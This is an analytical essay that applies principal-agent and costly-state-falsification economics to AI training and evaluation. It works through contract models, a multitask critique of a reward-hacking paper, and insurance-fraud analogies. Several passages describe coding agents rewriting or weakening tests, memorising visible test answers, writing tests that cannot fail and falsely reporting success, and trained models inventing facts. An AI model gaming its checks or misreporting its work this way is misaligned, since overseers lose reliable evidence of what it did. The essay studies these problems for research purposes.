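# Costly State Falsification and Principal-Agent Theory Applied to AI Evaluation

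## Principals, agents and the signals between them

Principal-agent theory is the part of economics that studies delegation under unequal information. A principal wants work done or a fact reported. An agent does the work or knows the fact, and the principal must pay, approve or refuse based on incomplete evidence. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, find this relationship between firms and workers, owners and managers, patients and doctors, and governments and taxpayers. In costly state falsification, the agent can falsify the evidence, but at a cost. AI developers face the same problem when they train or test a model, because the model's behaviour helps produce the evidence they use to reward it.

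A coding agent is an AI system that reads code, edits files and runs commands with little supervision. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a fault, runs a set of tests on the result and rewards the agent if the tests appear to pass. The developer wants software that works but sees only the test results, which don't always show whether it works.

The agent may skimp on whatever the tests miss. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long programming projects, measures the resulting shortfall with two sets of tests. The agent sees one set, which checks features individually, while a hidden set combines the same features as a user would. *SpecBench* calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap, where reward hacking means scoring well on a signal without achieving what the developer wanted it to measure. Some agents wrote features that worked alone but failed together. How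 much care the agent takes is an example of what economists call a hidden action (or moral hazard), a choice by the agent that the principal cannot observe.

The agent may also alter the evidence that the tests passed. *EvilGenie* (2025) places coding agents in a directory that holds the problem, a solution template, some of the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can edit all of these files, so it can rewrite the script to make any solution pass. *FrogNano* (2026), an account of training a small coding model, lists patches that weaken an existing test and commands that change how the testing software selects or evaluates tests. Such changes are falsification, because the agent makes one state of affairs look like another. The falsification cost is what the agent gives up to do so.

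Code that returns memorised answers to the visible test cases is near the border between skimping and falsification. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists overfitting to visible tests separately from tampering with the tests. But Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, offers a useful criterion from exam preparation. Kephart's costs of misrepresentation include the effort a student puts into learning how best to guess, which improves only the score, but not the effort of studying algebra, which has benefits beyond the score. By that standard, a table of memorised answers is falsification, even if the agent never touches a test file.

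Finally, the agent may misreport, which means making a false statement about its work or conduct. *FrogNano*'s list includes an agent that writes a new test that cannot fail and presents it as validation. According to *EPISTEME* (2026), an agent that has misbehaved can admit it, make a claim that the effects of its actions contradict, or justify what it did with a plausible reason. False reports help the agent only if somebody believes them. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) lists accepting a report of success without checking it among the evaluator weaknesses that coding agents have already exploited. Misreporting differs from falsification mainly in that it takes less effort. Writing "all tests pass" is just as easy when it is false, while convincingly faking a passing run takes some work.

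### The terms of the contract

In this example the developer is the principal, the party that sets the reward or makes the decision. The coding agent is the agent, the party whose behaviour or report affects the reward. The state is the fact the principal cares about, here whether the software works. (Hart and Holmstrom use "state of nature" more narrowly, for the chance events that combine with the agent's action to produce an outcome.) The signal is what the principal observes in place of the state, here the test result. A contract is a rule that assigns a payment or a decision to each signal the principal might see.

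Hart and Holmstrom present the choice of a contract as an optimisation problem. The principal settles on an action a that it wants from the agent, and looks for the cheapest payment rule w(x), where x is the signal, that will bring the action about. Let u be the value the agent places on a payment, k(a) the cost to the agent of action a, and ū what the agent could get elsewhere. The rule must satisfy two conditions:

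- Participation constraint: E[u(w(x)) | a] − k(a) ≥ ū. The agent must expect to do at least as well under the contract as outside it.
- Incentive compatibility: E[u(w(x)) | a] − k(a) ≥ E[u(w(x)) | a′] − k(a′) for every other action a′. The intended action must be the agent's best choice.

Some invented figures show how the conditions differ. Suppose that careful work costs the agent 4 and skimped work costs it 1. Careful work passes the tests nine times in ten, skimped work passes six times in ten, and the agent could earn nothing elsewhere. The developer pays w for a pass and nothing for a failure, and cannot fine the agent. Careful work then brings the agent 0.9w − 4 on average, and skimped work brings it 0.6w − 1. The agent will accept careful work once w reaches about 4.44, but will prefer it to skimped work only once w reaches 10. At that payment, the agent receives 9 on average for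 work that costs it 4. A developer who could watch the work would need to pay only 4 to secure it. The other 5 is an agency rent, the extra amount the agent gains because it can hide how carefully it works.

If the agent can also rewrite a failing test at a cost of 2, it can skimp, run the tests, rewrite them only when they fail, and collect 10 every time. Skimped work costs 1 and fails four times in ten, so rewriting costs 0.8 on average. The agent keeps an average of 8.2, compared with 5 for careful and honest work. The payment of 10 is therefore no longer incentive compatible, as it was when skimping was the only temptation. Any claim that a scheme is incentive compatible assumes a list of the agent's possible actions, and fails if that list omits a more profitable one.

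The arithmetic also depends on the developer giving the rewards it announced. Commitment is the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to a rule for tests, audits or rewards. In the model in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2015), the designer commits to a rule first, and the agent then chooses whichever signal serves it best under that rule. Hart and Holmstrom report that contract theory often relies on courts to enforce commitments, assuming penalties so large that no rational party would break an agreement, and they find this unsatisfactory. A developer dealing with a model has no court to rely on, but it can fix the tests and the scoring before training begins and not change them afterwards.

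Agents can hide information as well as actions. A manager may know how a project stands when the owner does not, even if the owner can see every decision the manager takes. Hart and Holmstrom also call this moral hazard when the agent learns the information after signing the contract, and adverse selection when the agent knew it beforehand. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply both ideas to language models. They argue that a model can hide information even from people who can read its parameters and record its output, because a supervisor does not automatically see what the model has read during a task, the computation inside a large network is hard to reconstruct from its parameters, and a model's explanation may be a story made up afterwards.

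### From human judgements to a reward

A test suite can supply a reward only where a program can check the answer. For qualities such as helpfulness or tone, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the process into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, people compare answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, usually a second neural network, which gives each answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

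The link between judgement and score is a formula. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the reward model predicts that people will prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states it. A lead of 1 in the score means a predicted preference of about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. The developer fits r so that these predictions match the recorded choices. The language model, written π, then trains on an objective that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives in its standard form:

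maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how much that movement counts against the reward. Without a restraint like this, training would raise the score in any way the reward model allowed. Lambert describes the reward signal as at best a proxy for the real objective.

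The economic terms correspond to parts of this procedure as follows.

| Economic term | Counterpart in RLHF |
|---|---|
| Principal | The developer, who relies on human raters |
| Agent | The language model in training |
| State | How good the answer really is |
| Signal | The raters' comparisons, and the score that the reward model derives from them |
| Contract | The rule that turns an answer into a reward: the reward model, with the KL penalty |
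| Hidden action | What the model did or left undone on the way to its answer |
| Falsification cost | Whatever reward the model forgoes by making a poor answer look good |
| Incentive compatibility | The behaviour that scores highest in training is the behaviour the developer intended |
| Participation constraint | No direct counterpart |
| Commitment | The developer fixes the scoring rule before training and does not revise it in response to the result |
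| Agency rent | Reward beyond the least that would have secured the same behaviour from a model with nothing hidden |

The coding agent fits the same scheme, with the test suite in place of the reward model. Training against tests in this way is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert treats as a newer stage of training that developers use alongside RLHF.

The comparison in the contract row has the longest history. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) traces it to a 2019 paper in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield treated the reward model as an incomplete contract, one that doesn't provide for every eventuality, and attributed reward hacking to the gaps. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) also argue that a designer cannot specify a complete reward, just as an employer cannot write a complete contract, so nobody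 can be sure what the trained system is optimising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise connects writing reward functions with economic models of imperfectly observed action.

Other rows of the table fit more loosely. The KL penalty discourages some deceptive answers because it heavily penalizes answers that the reference model would almost never give, but it also penalizes honest improvements that are equally unusual. Participation has no counterpart because a model in training receives no offer that it could refuse. By contrast, the agent in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) may reject a contract because its beliefs about the environment differ from the principal's. The whole table also treats a trained model as though it weighed penalties against rewards, which is open to doubt.

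### Four families of models

Economists have modelled unreliable evidence in several ways, most of which differ in c(s, t), the cost to the agent of making state s look like state t. Showing the true state costs nothing, so c(s, s) = 0. If the principal pays w(t) on seeing t, an agent in state s who displays t receives w(t) − c(s, t) after costs. Showing the true state is incentive compatible when w(s) ≥ w(t) − c(s, t) for every t the agent could display instead. In the earlier example, w is 10 for working software and 0 for broken software, and c(broken, working) is 2.

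| Family | Cost of making s look like t | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Zero for every s and t | The agent writes "all tests pass" in its summary, and nobody checks |
| Partially verifiable information | Zero for some pairs, infinite for the others | The agent can withhold a test log but cannot forge one that a separate, secure server has signed |
| Costly falsification | Positive and finite | The agent can rewrite a test, at the price of extra work |
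| Costly verification | The principal can pay a fee to learn s, whatever the agent displays | An engineer reviews the code line by line |

Kephart describes traditional mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for eliciting private information, as the special case in which misreporting costs nothing. Under partial verification, some misreports cost nothing and others are impossible. In his example, a trader in an online market can pretend to have arrived later than she did but never earlier. Finite costs are common in ordinary life. For example, a minor can buy a fake driving licence, and a borrower can use tricks to raise a credit score. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) divides the literature similarly. It places a 1986 paper by Green and Laffont among the models with costs of zero or infinity, and Lacker and Weinberg's *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*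 (1989) among the models of costly misreporting. The title of the 1989 paper gave the third family, costly state falsification, its name.

Costly verification differs from the other families because its defining cost is that of revealing the truth, not hiding it. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers two parties, one of whom has an uncertain income that the other cannot see. They agree beforehand on what the first will pay the second and on which incomes will trigger an audit. An audit reveals the income without error, and in Townsend's model the informed party bears its cost. He adds that an insurer might more naturally bear this cost, and that the parties can shift it between them through the terms of the contract, so it matters little if we treat it as the principal's.

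Which family a piece of evidence belongs to depends partly on how the developer sets up the evaluation. In a directory like *EvilGenie*'s, an agent can rewrite the test script at almost no cost. If the developer moves the script to a machine the agent cannot reach, the cost becomes infinite. For an agent that can break into that machine, the cost is still finite, and the developer may not know how large it is.

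## Hidden effort and measures that cover only part of quality

Moving a test script out of an agent's reach prevents the agent from rewriting the tests, but not from skimping on whatever they miss. Economists first studied this problem for a single kind of effort with a noisy measure, and later for work with several parts, only some of which the principal can measure. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom (2016) describes this as a move from models of pay for performance alone to models of employees with many tasks. The later models are closer to AI training, but they build on an earlier result about which evidence a contract should use.

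### Which signals belong in a contract

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an agent whose hidden effort a combines with luck to produce a result x. A fixed wage would protect the agent from bad luck but would give no reason to work. Pay that depends on x gives a reason to work, but exposes the agent to luck, and a risk-averse agent needs compensation for that. If the principal is indifferent to risk, the best payment rule w(x) satisfies

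1/u′(w(x)) = ν + μ · f_a(x, a)/f(x, a).

Here u′ is the value to the agent of slightly more pay, f is the probability density of result x given effort a, f_a is the change in that density as effort rises, and ν and μ are constants, with μ positive. The agent therefore earns more for results that extra effort makes more likely and less for results that it makes less likely.

In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long, on average, a machine will run before it breaks down. Effort a gives him disutility a², and he values a payment w at 2√w. If the owner could see his effort, the best contract in the numerical example would pay a flat 1/4 for an effort of 1. If the owner sees only the running time x, and gives the repairman's welfare the same weight as before, the best contract pays (x/2 + 1/4)², and effort falls to 1/2. Now suppose the machine also contains a part outside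 the repairman's control. An owner who can tell which part failed should pay him more when it was the part he doesn't control, and can then get any given effort from him for less money.

The general result is that an extra signal y improves the contract if and only if it is informative about effort. A signal is uninformative when

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

which means that once the principal knows x, y reveals nothing more about a. A second test suite that always passes and fails together with the first one would therefore add nothing, but a reviewer who notices careless work only occasionally would add something. Holmstrom points out that the result doesn't show how much a signal is worth, and that an informative signal may not help if the principal can use only simple contracts, such as linear ones. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without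 the First-Order Approach*, note that his condition also relies on the first-order approach, which replaces the agent's full choice of effort with the requirement that a small change in effort would not benefit the agent.

The conflict between incentives and insurance has no obvious counterpart in AI training. Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, so random noise in a score slows learning but doesn't change which behaviour scores best on average. Holmstrom leaves out risk-neutral agents because the principal can avoid moral hazard with them, but the principal can do so only when the result x includes everything the principal values. If the score omits something valuable, even a risk-neutral agent will misdirect its effort.

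### Effort moves towards what the principal measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces this problem through a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the basic skills on the tests.

Suppose that a teacher puts effort e₁ into basic skills and e₂ into higher-order thinking. The school sees only a noisy measure of e₁, and pays a rate α for each unit of it on top of a fixed salary. In the notation used here, the best rate is

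α = (B₁ − d·B₂) / (1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − d·C₁₂)), where d = C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the school's marginal benefits from each kind of effort. C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ are second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort, ρ is the teacher's risk aversion and σ² is the noise in the measure. The number d is how much e₂ the teacher gives up for each extra unit of e₁.

Suppose that the school can measure effort on basic skills perfectly, that each kind of effort is worth 1, and that d is 0.8. The best rate is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, even though effort on basic skills is worth 1. If effort on higher-order thinking were worth 1.5, the best rate would be −0.2, so the school would penalise good scores. A teacher who could lower the scores at no cost would do so to avoid the penalty, and the school would then do best to ignore the scores. The formula assumes that teachers would do some untested teaching without a bonus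 for it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom model a contractor working on a home. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor puts no effort into these. The contractor is happy to work up to some number of hours without a bonus, and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. If the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts every hour into finishing on time, which makes the job worthless. Under a fixed wage, the contractor still works the hours they are happy to work, and divides them as the owner asks. The fixed wage is therefore the best linear contract, even for a risk-neutral contractor.

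The result depends on the contractor's willingness to do some good work without a bonus. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the quality of its answers before reward training. A strong KL penalty loosely resembles a weak incentive because it limits how far the reward can move the model from that starting point.

The principal can also change the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that restricting competing activities can substitute for rewarding the desired one. In their model with two workers, the principal should assign the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to the other, and give the first worker stronger incentives.

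### Measures that are right only on average

In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) studies contracts that reward something other than the principal's objective. He shows that such contracts generally fail to produce the ideal behaviour even when the agent is risk neutral, and that the best contract depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the problem in Baker's model to the agent misallocating effort across circumstances the principal cannot tell apart, and show that this is mathematically equivalent to misallocating effort across tasks.

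This example shows why a measure can be correct on average and still mislead. Suppose an agent handles two equally common kinds of coding task and knows which kind it has. One unit of care adds 1 to the true value of either kind, but it adds 2 to the score on one kind and nothing to the score on the other. On average, a unit of care therefore adds 1 to the score, the same as it adds to the value. Taking *a* units of care costs *a*²/2. Ideally, the agent would take one unit of care on every task, for an average surplus (value minus cost) of 1/2.

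If the developer pays 1 per point of score, the agent takes two units of care on tasks where care raises the score and none on the others. The cost of that care equals its value, so the surplus is zero. If the developer pays 1/2 per point, the agent takes one unit of care on the tasks where care raises the score, and the average surplus is 1/4, the highest this measure allows. The developer should pay less per point than the average match between score and value would suggest, because the agent responds to the score on each task and not to the average.

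### Reward hacking as a multitask problem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI training. Their model has five axioms:

- The quality of an output has N dimensions, where N is at least 2.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, and K is less than N.
- The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
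- The agent has a limited budget of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- An agent with T tools faces at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact.

The last axiom matters only for their claim about tools. Effort eᵢ in dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The principal values the total Σwᵢgᵢ(eᵢ), where the wᵢ are weights rather than payments. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a similar total with different weights, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

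- For a measured dimension, w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ.
- For an unmeasured dimension, w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the evaluation's weight on dimension i. The alignment gap λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how far the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by the principal's objective, which the agent has partly adopted. Wang and Huang don't claim that a model literally performs this calculation. They propose estimating λ by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

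The distortion index is the ratio of the effective weight to the true one, Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ. It equals 1 − λ in every unmeasured dimension and is higher in every measured one. Wang and Huang use this to prove that unmeasured dimensions receive too little effort. They argue by contradiction, but a shorter argument gives the same result when every dimension receives some effort. The agent divides its budget so that one more unit of effort is worth the same to it everywhere, and the ideal division does likewise with the true weights:

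w̃ᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) = μ* for the agent, and wᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) = μ_ideal for the ideal.

The multipliers μ* and μ_ideal are the values of one extra unit of budget. Because returns diminish, dividing one equation by the other shows that the agent supplies more than the ideal effort exactly on those dimensions where Dᵢ > μ*/μ_ideal. Both allocations use the whole budget, so the agent cannot exceed the ideal everywhere or fall short of it everywhere, and μ*/μ_ideal therefore lies between the smallest D and the largest. The unmeasured dimensions have the smallest D, so they get less than the ideal effort.

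### Where the distortion index fails

Wang and Huang also use D to predict effort in the measured dimensions, but a small example shows that their rule is wrong. They state that when all dimensions share the same production function, a measured dimension with D above 1 receives too much effort and one with D below 1 receives too little.

Suppose that quality has three dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, and that effort e in a dimension produces output √e. The agent has 3 units of effort, so the ideal is one unit in each dimension. Let λ be 0.5, and let the evaluation give weights of 1.4 and 5 to the two dimensions it measures. Because output is √e, the agent's effort in each dimension is proportional to the square of that dimension's effective weight.

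| Dimension | Reward weight | Effective weight | D | Agent's effort | Ideal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, measured | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B, measured | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.53 | 1 |
| C, unmeasured | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 1 |

The evaluation's score is 38 per cent higher than it would be under the ideal division of effort, while true quality is 17 per cent lower. Dimension C receives too little effort, as the theorem requires. Dimension A receives too little as well, less than half its ideal effort, even though the evaluation overweights it and its D is 1.2. This happens because the evaluation overweights B by far more, so effort shifts to B from both A and C. A dimension receives more than its ideal effort only if its D exceeds the ratio of the multipliers, here about 0.94/0.50 = 1.89.

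The rule can also fail in the other direction. If the reward weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold is about 0.69, and the first dimension receives 1.71 units of effort even though its D is only 0.9.

Wang and Huang suggest that developers calculate D before deployment, using reward weights from a reward model's gradients and true weights from experts, and treat a high D as a warning of too much effort. But the threshold depends on the weights of every dimension, including those nobody has thought to measure. Without knowing the threshold, a developer can be sure only that the dimension with the largest D gets too much effort and the one with the smallest gets too little.

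Wang and Huang's explanation of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, needs the same correction. They argue that when a reward model overweights user satisfaction relative to accuracy, the agent will over-invest in pleasing the user. This is right if those are the only two dimensions. If the reward model overweights a third quality even more, such as length, satisfaction could be in the same position as dimension A.

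Wang and Huang state that a dimension with a higher D receives more effort, but their proof assumes that the true weights are equal. With λ at 0.5, an unmeasured dimension with a true weight of 4 has an effective weight of 2 and a D of 0.5, yet it receives more effort than dimension A would with a D of 1.2. When output is √e, D correctly ranks how much effort each dimension receives relative to its own ideal.

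### Do more tools make hacking worse?

Wang and Huang claim that reward hacking grows "without bound" as developers give an agent more tools. Each tool can interact with every other, so the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions that evaluation covers, K/N, approaches zero. This follows from the axioms. But to conclude that distortion worsens as coverage falls, Wang and Huang rely on their first theorem, which shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete.

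In fact it can fall. When output is √e, the agent achieves this fraction of the ideal value:

Σwᵢw̃ᵢ / √(Σwᵢ² · Σw̃ᵢ²).

Suppose that an evaluation covers ten dimensions and gives each its correct weight of 1, that λ is 0.5, and that every uncovered dimension also has a weight of 1.

| Total dimensions | Share covered | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 33% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.5% |
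| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

As the uncovered share of the work grows, the loss first grows and then shrinks. The agent divides effort among the uncovered dimensions in the right proportions, because only their true weights matter there. Once these dimensions make up most of the work, the extra effort on the ten covered dimensions is a small part of the total. With no coverage, the distortion would disappear, much as it does under Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. This odd result arises partly because the model fixes both the budget and λ, so a reward can redirect effort but can't elicit more of it or teach a skill.

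The proof also uses only the number of uncovered dimensions, not their importance. If the 990 uncovered dimensions in the last row had weights of 0.01 instead of 1, the loss would be only about 0.1 per cent. But a single uncovered dimension, such as whether the agent's code exposes private data, could matter a great deal. More tools could make reward hacking worse, particularly if they also raised λ, but counting dimensions is not enough to show that they do.

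Wang and Huang consider the objection that one reward model could judge an agent's whole performance. They reply that a single score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the model. But the reward in their own model is also a single weighted sum, and if that sum gave every dimension its true weight, the distortion would vanish. The difficulty is getting the weights right, which adding more scores wouldn't do. Wang and Huang separately conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would degrade the evaluation itself.

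### When omitted qualities can fall without limit

An earlier model, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), does produce unlimited losses under different assumptions. It describes the world by L attributes. The principal values all of them, but the agent's reward depends on only J. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

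Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward will be at its minimum in that state. If one were not, the agent could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the agent will eventually push the principal's utility below any given level, whichever incomplete reward it has. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for the principal, and at least one attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system optimises advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but not content diversity or community well-being.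 Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

Wang and Huang's model doesn't lead to the same result for two reasons. Their agent still cares somewhat about the principal's objective, because λ is less than 1, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent doesn't care about it at all. Quality in Wang and Huang's model also cannot fall below zero, so even an agent that completely neglects a dimension can do only limited damage to it. Whether losses have a limit thus depends on how much harm the agent can do in the areas that the reward omits, not on how many areas it omits.

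Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold constant every attribute the reward omits. Any increase in a suitably chosen reward then benefits the principal, but they acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is for the principal to keep revising the reward so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This produces steady improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the principal to keep up. If the agent may waste resources, the best guarantee available is to switch it off immediately.

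A principal who revises the reward gives up commitment to a fixed rule. This is harmless in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because the agent optimises its current reward. An agent that anticipated the revisions might try to influence them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their remedy requires the agent not to hinder the principal's changes.

### Which predictions researchers have tested

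Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence about human workers from how firms organise sales and retailing. Studies of the electronics industry found that firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Both patterns fit the theory that employers weaken incentives in order to protect qualities they can't measure, but neither comes from an experiment.

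The closest test of whether language models' effort follows the reward is an experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models built from the same two families, and used the average score from two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. By the end of training, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in the training score had no matching gain in the stand-in. The rest was real improvement by this measure, which a theoretical model with a fixed budget of effort leaves out.

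How the models changed depended on what each reward model scored highly. The Qwen reward model scored confident details above honest uncertainty, and the models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and companies, in 97 to 100 per cent of probes. The two starting models had done so in 83 and 95 per cent. The Llama reward model gave high scores to displays of diligence, and the models trained against it left 67 and 98 per cent of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Neither reward model checked facts, and the share of correct answers fell in all four combinations of starting model and reward model, as multitask theory predicts for a quality that the reward does not cover.

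Sycophancy did not increase. The stand-in gave much lower scores to answers that adopted a user's mistaken suggestion, but the training reward models scored them about the same as other answers. The result fits the principle that effort follows reward weights, and suggests that sycophancy grows only when the reward favours it.

Wang, Du and colleagues describe Wang and Huang's paper as a theoretical counterpart to their own measure of unmatched gains. Their experiment doesn't test the distortion index, because they did not estimate λ or the principal's true weights. Their stand-in for true quality is also built from reward models, so it would miss any fault those models share with the ones used in training.

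The same experiment offers weak support for restrained incentives. With a KL penalty of β = 0.001, the stand-in fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 when β was 0.01 or 0.05. But the run at 0.001 was exploratory, and the other two settings had only one run each. In the main runs, at β = 0.005, quality mostly levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. That doesn't contradict Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem concerns optimisation without such a restraint. A 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues gives some indirect support to their case for revising the reward. According to a summary by Wang, Du and colleagues, repeating RLHF reduces the gap between measured and true reward, with smaller gains in each round.

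The claim about tools remains untested. Wang and Huang suggest testing it by giving the same base model tool sets of different sizes and measuring quality in the dimensions that the evaluation ignores. The experiment would also need to weight each dimension by its importance to the principal, because the number of gaps could grow without the harm growing.

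## Costly state falsification

The multitask models leave out falsification, and much of the economic work on it concerns insurance. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) describes policyholders who spend resources building up a claim so that the insurer won't detect the exaggeration. If the insurer cannot audit claims, its main defence is to choose how the payment varies with the size of the claim.

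### How steeply a reward can rise

The earlier condition for honesty, rearranged, limits how far the reward can rise between the true state s and any other state t that the agent could display:

w(t) − w(s) ≤ c(s, t) for every s and t.

If faking costs an agent 0.3 for each unit of apparent quality, the reward can rise by at most 0.3 per unit before faking becomes profitable. An agent could make work of quality 50 look like 90 at a cost of 12, so the developer can pay at most 12 more for 90 than for 50, even if the improvement is worth 40. When faking costs little, the developer must therefore offer weak incentives, even to an agent that would never have faked anything.

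A pass mark violates the constraint because the reward jumps at that score. If the developer pays a bonus of 6 for reaching a score of 80, every agent whose work deserves a score between 60 and 80 gains by faking the difference. A later section covers how to design pass-fail tests when agents can fake their scores.

*Insurance design and arson-type risks* (Lauzier, 2024) applies the same reasoning to people who damage their own property to enlarge a claim. For example, a cyclist who has had an accident could take a sledgehammer to the bicycle before photographing it. With each further unit of damage, the owner loses that unit of value plus β for the effort of causing it, so to deter this, the insurance payment can rise by at most 1 + β per unit of loss.

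Suppose that β is zero and that a policy pays nothing for losses below 500 and the loss minus 100 for losses of 500 or more. A cyclist with a loss of 300 would do another 200 of damage to collect 400, ending up 200 better off. Anyone with a loss between 100 and 500 would gain by raising the loss to 500.

Lauzier proves that an insurer should never offer a policy that encourages owners to add damage. The insurer can instead calculate what each owner would gain under such a policy, after subtracting the extra damage, and pay that amount for the original loss. In the example, the new policy pays the loss minus 100 for every loss above 100. The cyclist with a loss of 300 receives 200 and does not damage the bicycle further. Owners are as well off as before, while the insurer no longer pays for the extra damage and can charge a lower premium.

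This argument doesn't depend on how the owner feels about risk, so it would also apply to an agent that maximises its average reward. But being able to cause damage can hurt owners. If each claim costs the insurer a fixed amount to process, the ideal policy would refuse small claims and pay generously for large ones, as the first policy did. Lauzier shows that owners would be better off if they could bind themselves not to cause damage, because insurers could then offer them such a policy.

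*Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 2002) studies liability insurers facing claimants who can falsify their losses at a cost. It finds that insurers should pay less than an extra dollar for each extra dollar claimed. This makes exaggeration less attractive but also leaves some honest claimants with less than their full loss.

### Insuring an income that its owner can disguise

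In *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, a risk-neutral party with a fixed income insures a risk-averse party with a random one. Both parties can see the random income, but the risk-averse party can falsify what they see. Here the risk-averse party is tempted to look poor rather than successful, but the constraint works in the same way.

Full insurance would leave the risk-averse party with the same amount whatever its income, so its payment to the insurer would have to rise by one unit for every extra unit of income. The payment would be negative in bad times, when the insurer pays out. But if hiding a unit of income costs only 0.3 units, the party would rather hide it than hand it over. The payment can therefore rise by at most 0.3 per unit of income, and the party bears at least 0.7 of any change in its income.

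Lacker and Weinberg find the best contract among those that give the insured party no reason to falsify income. For a broad class of falsification costs, this contract is flat over the lowest incomes and then rises with a slope of less than one. Under a mild further condition, it consists of straight segments. The slope reads most naturally as that of the insured party's payment to the insurer, because the threat of falsification limits this payment. On that reading, hiding income does not reduce the payment where the contract is flat, and where it rises, the reduction is no greater than the cost of hiding the income.

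Lacker and Weinberg find that the optimal contract may involve some falsification, though never at the highest incomes. Clausen (2011), in *Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals*, quotes their summary of when honesty is optimal: the agent must not be too risk averse, or the cost of falsification must not be too convex. The cost is convex if each further unit of falsification costs more than the last.

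### Why a principal might tolerate some faking

Suppose that exaggerating by an amount x costs the agent x²/2. An exaggeration of 1 costs 0.5, but an exaggeration of 0.01 costs only 0.00005. If the reward rises with the report, even slowly, the agent gains from some small exaggeration. Only a flat reward removes every incentive to exaggerate, but it gives the agent no reason to work and provides no insurance, so a principal who wants effort or insurance must accept some exaggeration.

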